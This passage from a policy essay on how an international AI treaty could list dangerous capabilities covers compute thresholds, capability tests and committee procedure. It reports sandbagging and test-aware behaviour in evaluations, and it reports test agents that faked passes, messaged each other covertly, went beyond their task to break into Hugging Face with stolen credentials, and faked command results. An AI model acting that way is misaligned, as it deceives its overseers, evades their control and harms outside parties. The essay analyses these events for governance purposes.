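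*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, because a scene with an obvious hazard may also look more like a test. Suspicion can also lead to unsafe actions. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

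*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gives better evidence of cause and effect. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

Nearly all of this concerns how models behave, whereas a capability entry depends on what they can do. In a capability test, the corresponding danger is that a model could recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The test could then miss a listed capability even with a generous token budget. Inspectors could reduce the risk by making tests resemble real work and by looking at a model's internal activity, but a treaty shouldn't rely on a single negative result.

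### Named models

A model's name is the easiest thing to list, but it describes the danger poorly. Developers replace their models every few months, and others can cheaply alter or imitate a listed one, as an earlier section showed.

A model's abilities can change even if its name doesn't. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. An entry for "Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions, and an inspector who had tested only the older one would have underestimated the newer one.

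Naming a model still makes sense as an emergency measure. If testers find that a particular model can do something dangerous, officials can restrict it by name immediately while they draft a broader entry, much as British ministers controlled seven named orphines before the wider definition was ready. Such an entry would seldom cover harmless work by mistake, but officials can't write it until somebody has found the danger.

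### Training methods

Listing methods would mean restricting how developers make a model. Under the definitions in *Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, the sister version of MIRI's draft, methods include a model's architecture (how its parts connect), the rule for adjusting its parameters, ways of choosing or generating training data, and ways of dividing the work between chips. They don't include techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

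A permitted method might be a standard architecture trained in a standard way on a described type of data. Scher and colleagues restrict methods that would let developers work outside monitored buildings, so a banned method might be a technique for training one model across many small sites. Their draft also covers AI research beyond machine learning and better ways to design and make AI chips.

Inspectors could check a developer's code against a list of permitted methods fairly mechanically, but a ban that depends on what a method might lead to would be much harder to apply. The same draft restricts improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Two competent researchers could read a paper on a new training algorithm and disagree about whether the algorithm would do that, particularly if nobody had tried it on a large model. Under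 the draft, officials would answer researchers' questions about where the line is, so in practice the list would consist largely of their rulings.

A treaty can name an algorithm, but some of the most important improvements may not be distinct methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. A treaty would struggle to ban developers from choosing data more carefully.

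Methods also spread as ideas. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chemicals, but not a method that a researcher remembers when she changes jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They suggest interviewing researchers and tracking where some of them work, but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative approach unnoticed. Limits on computing power might slow the development of new methods, because researchers have to test them in experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that some innovations take many operations to develop.

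Publishing a precise entry can also draw attention to the method it names. Most ideas for improving AI fail, and readers would learn from an official ban that this one works well enough to alarm governments. The sponsors of the joint Novichok proposal reduced a similar risk by describing a broad family of chemicals, but a broad ban on AI methods would cover a lot of ordinary research.

Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent for keeping dangerous knowledge secret. Since 1946, information about making atomic weapons has been secret by default, even when a private person works it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that purported to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case as moot. Whether the rule is constitutional therefore remains unsettled. By suing, the government also suggested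 that the article was at least partly right.

A whitelist avoids the problem because it omits the techniques officials fear. It also lets inspectors check a method before training starts. But the field changes so quickly that the queue for approval would be long.

### Compute

Training compute has a major advantage over the other three because it can be estimated before training begins. The standard estimate, used in the earlier fine-tuning example, is six operations per parameter per training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to process the token, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

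Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. An inspector could check the figure from the hardware, with a second formula from the guidelines of the European Commission (2025): the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their top speed, times the share of that speed they achieve. If the company used 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of top speed for 26.3 days, the inspector would get:

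10,000 × (2.27 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The two methods need different evidence, so a company that lied about its model would also have to hide chips or shorten its records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that firms that rent out computing power can verify its use without seeing a developer's secrets. Outsiders without these firms' access often have to guess. Epoch AI found that several developers disclosed too little for it to estimate their models' training compute directly.

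Inspectors would agree on whether most models cross the threshold, but not on borderline ones. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. For the example above, an acceptable estimate could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so it could fall on either side of the threshold.

They would also need the same rules for counting compute. The Commission includes the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer throws away. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because in 2024 the later stages usually used about 1% as much compute. That argument has weakened because later-stage training was growing about tenfold every four months by September 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

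### Why the same compute buys more each year

A compute threshold works only if models below it are mostly safe. This becomes less true as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and estimates of how fast they are improving differ enormously.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises a widely used 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold or 60-fold for 2023–2025, depending on how it averages the data.

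The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today and assumes that each rate continues. The last column uses the threshold below which MIRI's draft would let anyone train a model without permission.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1 × 10²³ | 3 years |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |

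At the highest rate, the capability would drop below the draft's lower limit before a typical Stockholm listing had got halfway.

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 figure covers only the main stage of training, while MIRI's includes later stages and follows the most efficient model to reach each level of capability. MIRI's figure therefore shows how little compute developers need to catch up with something that others have already done. This makes it more relevant to a treaty, since the aim would usually be to stop a known capability from spreading, but it is also less certain. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80% range from twofold to two-hundredfold.

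Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some algorithms save a much larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, and that progress at small scales had been far slower than others assumed. If this is right, a group with a few unmonitored chips would benefit less than a large company. Epoch AI takes the finding seriously but points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times larger.

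Distillation gives developers a more direct way around a threshold. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The Commission's rules don't count the operations that went into training the original. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid double counting, but it means a capable copy can look like a small model.

Developers can also allocate their compute differently. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI attributes this to training models to reason step by step, which cut the compute needed in the main training stage roughly tenfold for the same performance. It expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute again, so the link between compute and capability had weakened but still existed.

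Compute spent after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. One recent model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when AISI gave it 20 times as many tokens, though its training compute stayed the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main compute thresholds count compute spent after training. It suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts.

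*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines training and inference compute by adding their logarithms with suitable weights. This would track capability better, but it would lose much of the advantage of using training compute, which is that developers know the amount in advance. They don't know how long future customers will let a model run, and if the model is open-weight, they have no way of finding out.

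One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models. Even a fixed threshold covers more models each year, because developers keep building larger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler write that evidence that models just above a threshold are harmless, or a growing burden on small developers, could justify raising it instead.

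If the threshold kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because a treaty that limited only compute would become harder to enforce every year.

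### Compute to trigger testing, capability to trigger control

Several researchers want to use compute and capability tests in sequence, because compute is easy to measure early but is a poor guide to danger, which capability tests can assess better at a later stage. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, and would then use the test results to help decide what restrictions follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same division, with compute as an "initial filter" and capability as the "key trigger" for further safety measures.

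The AI researcher Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling hard-coded ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what thresholds are for. Her criticism is damaging if a treaty uses compute to decide which models are dangerous, but much less so if it uses compute only to decide which models must be examined. Even then, a threshold works badly if it misses dangerous models, and the newer efficiency figures make that more likely than it seemed in 2024. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first screen but thinks governments also need ways to monitor and control models in use.

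If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* already contains a version of the combination. Developers would have to report medium-sized training runs in advance and hand over partly trained versions on request. A run would count as approved if officials didn't respond within 30 days, though they could ask for more time. If monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", officials could pause that run or a whole class of runs. Testing during training partly solves the timing problem, because inspectors might notice a capability before the model is finished. But the draft doesn't define "worrisome", which is the hardest part to draft.

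A workable entry could describe a capability, with an annex setting out the test procedure and minimum token budget. Any developer planning a run above a compute threshold would have to notify the treaty body in advance, allow tests during and after training, and secure the parameters until the results were in. If the tests confirmed that the model had the capability, it would come under the treaty's controls. Otherwise the developer could proceed, but the model would be tested again when better tools appeared or when cheaper computing let users run it for longer.

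It would help to catch models that the filter misses if officials could test smaller models when they had grounds for suspicion, much as the Commission can designate models below its threshold. Officials would also need to review the threshold at least once a year, and probably more often if MIRI's estimates are more accurate than the older ones. I would leave banned methods off the public list, except those that threaten monitoring itself, such as training across hidden sites.

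| What the entry names | Would inspectors agree? | Could they know in time? | Would it last? | Evasion and harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability | Only with a fixed test procedure | During training at the earliest, and tests miss some cases | Yes, though the tests need updating | Hard to evade if the tests work; may cover useful defensive tools |
| A named model | Yes, for an exact version | Only after somebody finds the danger | Usually a few months | Easy to evade with an altered or new model; covers little harmless work |
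| A banned method | Often not | Only with access to code or researchers | Until somebody finds another method | Easy to hide on a small scale; may cover ordinary research |
| A whitelist of methods | Mostly | Before training, from the code | Only with constant additions | Hard to evade in monitored buildings; holds up harmless inventions |
| Training compute | Yes, except near the threshold | Before training | No, as the compute needed falls perhaps 3 to 60 times a year | Distillation and longer use get round it; covers many harmless large models |
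| Compute for testing, then capability for control | As well as the test procedure allows | Before training for the duty to test, later for control | With regular changes to threshold and tests | Can miss small models; harmless large ones mostly face only testing |

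## Could an expert committee list dangerous AI in practice?

An expert committee could have used evidence made public in 2026 to complete most of the procedure for listing one dangerous AI capability, the ability to carry out a cyberattack on a live network without human direction. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out such an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The committee would have known a good deal about what the agents did but much less about which safeguards would have stopped them, and it would have depended on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

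### An illustration: nomination and screening

In this hypothetical example, a treaty already obliges its members to restrict any AI capability on its list, and its review committee follows the Stockholm Convention's stages. The proposal and screening criteria are also invented, but the evidence is real.

The fullest outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 left one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks,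 and their recorded reasoning suggests they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked so they could fake a pass.

A member government would have to propose and define the capability. "Without human direction" could mean that no person chooses the target or the steps. The July attack fits that definition, because the agents' instructions covered only the test programs, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

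The proposal would also have to say what counts as one system. The agents pooled their discoveries and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a test of a single copy might miss the capability. A careful proposer would therefore cover any AI system "including copies working together". About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. Those shares don't show whether Sol could have reached the same milestones without the other model.

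The committee would have little evidence about other developers. Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. But companies mostly choose what to disclose. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them* that even the OPCW can't make an AI company hand over its test results.

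The committee would then screen the proposal against a set of properties, as the Stockholm committee does.

| Invented criterion | Evidence from 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system works for long periods without direction | Agents ran for days, chose a target and divided up the work | Whether one agent, or another company's model, could do it |
| It can reach computers outside the developer's control | Agents got onto the internet and used another company's test environment as a base for the attack | How far the intrusion went |
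| Its spread is hard to reverse | Nobody can recall a published model | Whether any open-weight model has the capability |
| It can do serious harm | Agents used stolen credentials to get into private systems | A case with serious damage |

The proposal would probably pass, because screening asks whether a danger is plausible enough to study.

### The risk profile

The committee would next have to decide whether serious harm was likely enough to justify global action. It could be sure the break-in happened, since OpenAI admitted it. The details are less certain because of how the investigation worked.

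The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove anything that wasn't public, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs were adequate. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after the period under review.

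The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and was one of the models involved in the attack. METR could not rule out that it had misled them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

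METR also disclosed that a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. A treaty that gave investigators a right of entry would remove that worry, which is better than relying on investigators to resist it.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached only one set of customer assets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it was testing hacking ability. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. A sceptical committee member could fairly call this a single incident under unusual conditions, though a supporter could answer that thieves, or users of an open-weight model, would switch the filters off too.

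In June, a group of intelligence agencies also warned of AI-powered attacks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In September, OpenAI said its new Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer has some reason to advertise its product's power, but the statement also committed OpenAI to restricting Astra.

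The committee would still lack a repeatable experiment. Outsiders couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away, and they couldn't safely release a similar model onto real networks. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) warns that testing the most extreme risks in real environments could itself do irreversible harm. Evaluators would have to combine tests on simulated networks with records of real accidents. I think that would be enough for a risk profile, but a determined minority could delay the profile, as one did with the brominated dioxins.

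### Controls, decision and entry into force

METR's timeline shows that fixing one flaw was not enough. On 26 June an agent gained full control of the shared software store. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw and switched to a clean copy of the store on 6 July, then approved a restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the new copy. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

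The committee could consider several controls:

- running hacking tests on computers with no route to the internet
- watching for agents that communicate without permission, and stopping them
- limiting the strongest hacking functions to vetted users, as OpenAI planned to do at first with Astra
- reporting serious incidents to the treaty body within days

The committee would have little independent evidence on how well any of them work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings. That is useful, but a committee would want to choose its own reviewers.

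A complete ban would also hurt defenders, who use the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do, so the committee would probably recommend a restriction with an exemption. The entry might read: "Any AI system, including copies working together, that completes the intrusion test in Part 2 without a person choosing its steps. Exemption: work that a network's owner has authorised in writing."

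Somebody would have to write Part 2. ExploitGym wouldn't be suitable in its present form, because an estimated 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Those impossible tasks made agents more likely to cheat, and an inspector can't learn anything about a model's ability from its failure at one.

Governments would then vote, and the result would depend on the voting rule as much as on the evidence. If a member had made the proposal on 1 September 2026 and nobody objected, the listing could bind members about a year later on the CWC's timetable, or in 2031 on Stockholm's. By either date developers would have replaced the models in the July attack, but the entry would cover any successor with the same capability. Developers would need a short grace period to test systems already on sale.

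### Acting before the harm

The July case was fortunate in that the agents left a detailed record and apparently did little damage. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. A committee that waits for incidents could get its next good evidence from a disaster.

Chemical regulators reduce this problem by screening for properties. *Is Persistence a Hazard?* (2026) recalls that PCBs, once common in electrical equipment, seemed safe because small doses did not make people ill quickly. They lasted so long that they had spread around the world before researchers recognised the harm. Estimates of a safe dose also kept falling. West Virginia's drinking-water guideline for PFOA, one of the PFAS, was 150 micrograms per litre in 2002, and the federal limit announced for it later was 4 nanograms:

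150,000 ÷ 4 = 37,500

The guideline was therefore 37,500 times looser than the later limit. Some scientists want regulators to act on high persistence alone, which *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* calls the "persistence-sufficient approach". The Stockholm Convention also requires evidence of accumulation, transport and harm.

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) proposed limiting AI systems with "Property X", their term for a combination of agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. They argued that these traits are dangerous in themselves and that developers could provide most of AI's benefits without them. A committee could look for such traits before anyone was hurt. OpenAI called the main model in the July attack the "highly-persistent internal model", which suggests that the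 company had noticed a relevant trait, although it may have chosen the name after the attack.

But customers want AI agents that can do long-range planning, so a treaty that banned Property X would ban a large part of the industry's products. PFAS raise the same problem because manufacturers use them for their durability. A rule would be easier to defend if these traits triggered secure testing, with restrictions only if the tests found a listed capability. That rule would have to apply inside the company, because the July agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the main model to anyone.

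### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A committee might also have to judge evidence that it couldn't safely make public. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact timelines. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

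Secrecy was probably right here, since publishing the method could have helped attackers before companies had changed their systems. But it leaves outsiders with little to examine. In July, Anthropic had openly described two other findings: an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. A committee that relied on published work would therefore learn more about findings like these than about more serious ones.

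Governments can also confuse people when they summarise secret evidence. On 2 December, three US federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, but a notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both may be accurate, because a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers could not check.

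A committee could sometimes test a claim without learning the method. If a company said that its model could break a cipher, the committee could generate new keys, keep them secret and ask the company to recover them. This test would work only for a complete, practical attack. If a discovery made an attack need a thousand times less computation but the attack was still impractical, a few specialists with security clearance would have to read the mathematics and report their conclusion to the other members.

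Members would then have to trust the specialists, which would be hard for China if the evidence came from American companies through the American government. It helps a little that two competing companies found weaknesses separately, though outsiders can't tell whether they found the same ones. A treaty could also set a date for disclosing the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and once most users had done the same, there would be less reason to keep the evidence secret.

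The committee could list the capability without publishing the flaw. An entry for AI systems that "find practical attacks on widely used encryption" gives attackers no technique. The companies did something similar when they urged everyone to move to the new standards without naming the algorithms at risk.

### When the leading states refuse

A listing would achieve little without the United States and China. If the American government objected to the cyberattack entry, its objection would block the entry under a consensus rule. Under an opt-out rule, the entry would bind every other country but not the United States, where OpenAI is based.

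Each leading state would also fear losing its position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead this short makes refusing tempting, but refusing would add little safety because a rival will soon have the same capability.

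Finke thinks states are more likely to join if they have a plausible way to leave, and suggests letting a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about as long, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider begins to catch up. The notice period would be fairly short, since 72% of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer ones.

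Trade pressure is another possible answer. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify countries that meet safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules for HFCs work in a similar way. Restrictions on AI trade would put more pressure on countries that buy AI and chips than on the United States, which sells them.

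### Short lists and stale entries

Even a treaty with willing members and a working procedure for adding to its control list can be slow to do so. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, oversees a convention on the paints that keep barnacles off ships. According to IMO's *International Convention on the Control of Harmful Anti-fouling Systems on Ships*, governments adopted it in 2001 with controls on one group of chemicals, the organotins, and a technical group to review others. They added another chemical, cybutryne, in 2021, and the controls on it took effect in 2023. That was the only addition in twenty years, though perhaps few other paints deserved a ban.

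An AI treaty that began with an empty list would have a worse problem, because its members would never have agreed that anything belonged on it. The first proposal would reopen the argument over whether to restrict AI at all. Negotiators could avoid this by naming two or three capabilities in the original text, just as the Stockholm Convention named its first 12 chemicals. If they couldn't agree on even one, they would have reason to doubt that they would agree later.

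A mistaken entry could also stay on the list after the reason for it had gone. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early. For AI, he recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them safely.

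Asking experts whether AI is "safe" would make removal from the list depend on a very broad judgement, and governments might weigh the dangers differently. Finke therefore considers asking experts narrower technical questions. For the cyberattack entry, the committee could be asked every year whether well-defended networks now withstand attacks by the listed systems. Companies would work hard to get the answer they wanted, so the committee would have to choose the networks.

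### Forbidding by default

All these objections assume that an activity is legal until somebody lists it. Governments have reversed that rule once, for dumping waste at sea. The London Convention of 1972 banned the dumping of materials on a "black list", required special permits for those on a "grey list", and required only a general permit for everything else. Its 1996 protocol bans all dumping except of materials on a "reverse list", according to IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes and Other Matter*.

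Under the reverse list, uncertainty counts against dumping, so an unstudied material stays on shore. One drawback is that fewer countries have joined the stricter protocol, which has 56 parties twenty years after it came into force, compared with 87 for the older convention. Members also have to keep the list of permitted materials up to date. They amended the protocol in 2006 and 2009 to allow carbon storage under the seabed, according to Maritime Professional's *Decade Old Waste Dumping Treaty* (2016).

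Several AI proposals take the same approach. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get a "Training Authorization" covering the model's details, timetable, computing power and data centres before training starts. MIRI's draft would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests letting chips run only approved models, because inspectors can't easily rule out forbidden capabilities in an unknown model.

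Stopping chips from performing listed training operations looks technically harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this as low and says it "may be impossible".

However, an approved list still depends on showing that a model is safe enough. *Verifying Restrictions* finds serious weaknesses in every current way of doing this, whether developers filter the training data, train the model to refuse or test what it can do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, but accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Officials who insisted on that standard today would approve almost nothing, and if they accepted less, they would be relying on the same imperfect tests as a committee that lists hazards.

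American law could be another obstacle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that requiring approval before a company releases a model could count as a prior restraint, which is a government restriction on speech before anyone hears it. Outright bans on development would carry even more legal risk if courts decide that the constitution's free-speech guarantee covers AI.

Forbidding by default makes most sense where a mistake is permanent and the ban affects few people. Publishing the parameters of a leading model fits both conditions, because only a handful of companies make such models and none can take the parameters back. A default ban makes much less sense for ordinary research, where thousands of people would have to wait for permission to do harmless work.

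### Limits first, or a framework first?

Scher and colleagues go further and want limits on training from the first day. They give three main reasons. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspection. And with every year of delay, more AI chips spread around the world and become harder to track.

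The July break-in supports the first two reasons. OpenAI learned what its agents could do when they did it, and the danger came from running a model that already existed. The political case for immediate limits is weaker, since even Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Others who favour direct limits include the campaign group PauseAI and Tolga Bilge, who would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Miotti and Wasil propose a far lower cap of 10²¹, which members would review at least once a year. Their treaty would therefore also have a procedure for later changes, but it would start with a limit in force.

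Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention with later protocols, because governments could agree on general duties while the science and the politics are still unsettled. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want one, and list nine possible protocols. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a reason for caution about this approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the treaty, but that doing so had given none of them a duty specific to general-purpose models.

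Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that governments can create a major new treaty soon. They expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and shared norms, which might make a treaty easier to reach later. Rivalry between the leading states strongly supports their view, but a voluntary norm would not have given anyone the right to inspect OpenAI's systems in July.

Some proposals fall between these positions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour early agreements that define the capabilities of concern and allow stricter monitoring later. Scholefield and colleagues would set a compute threshold at the start and require audits above it. Under their proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes could therefore have halted OpenAI's tests after the outage on 4 July,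 if OpenAI had been required to tell them about it.
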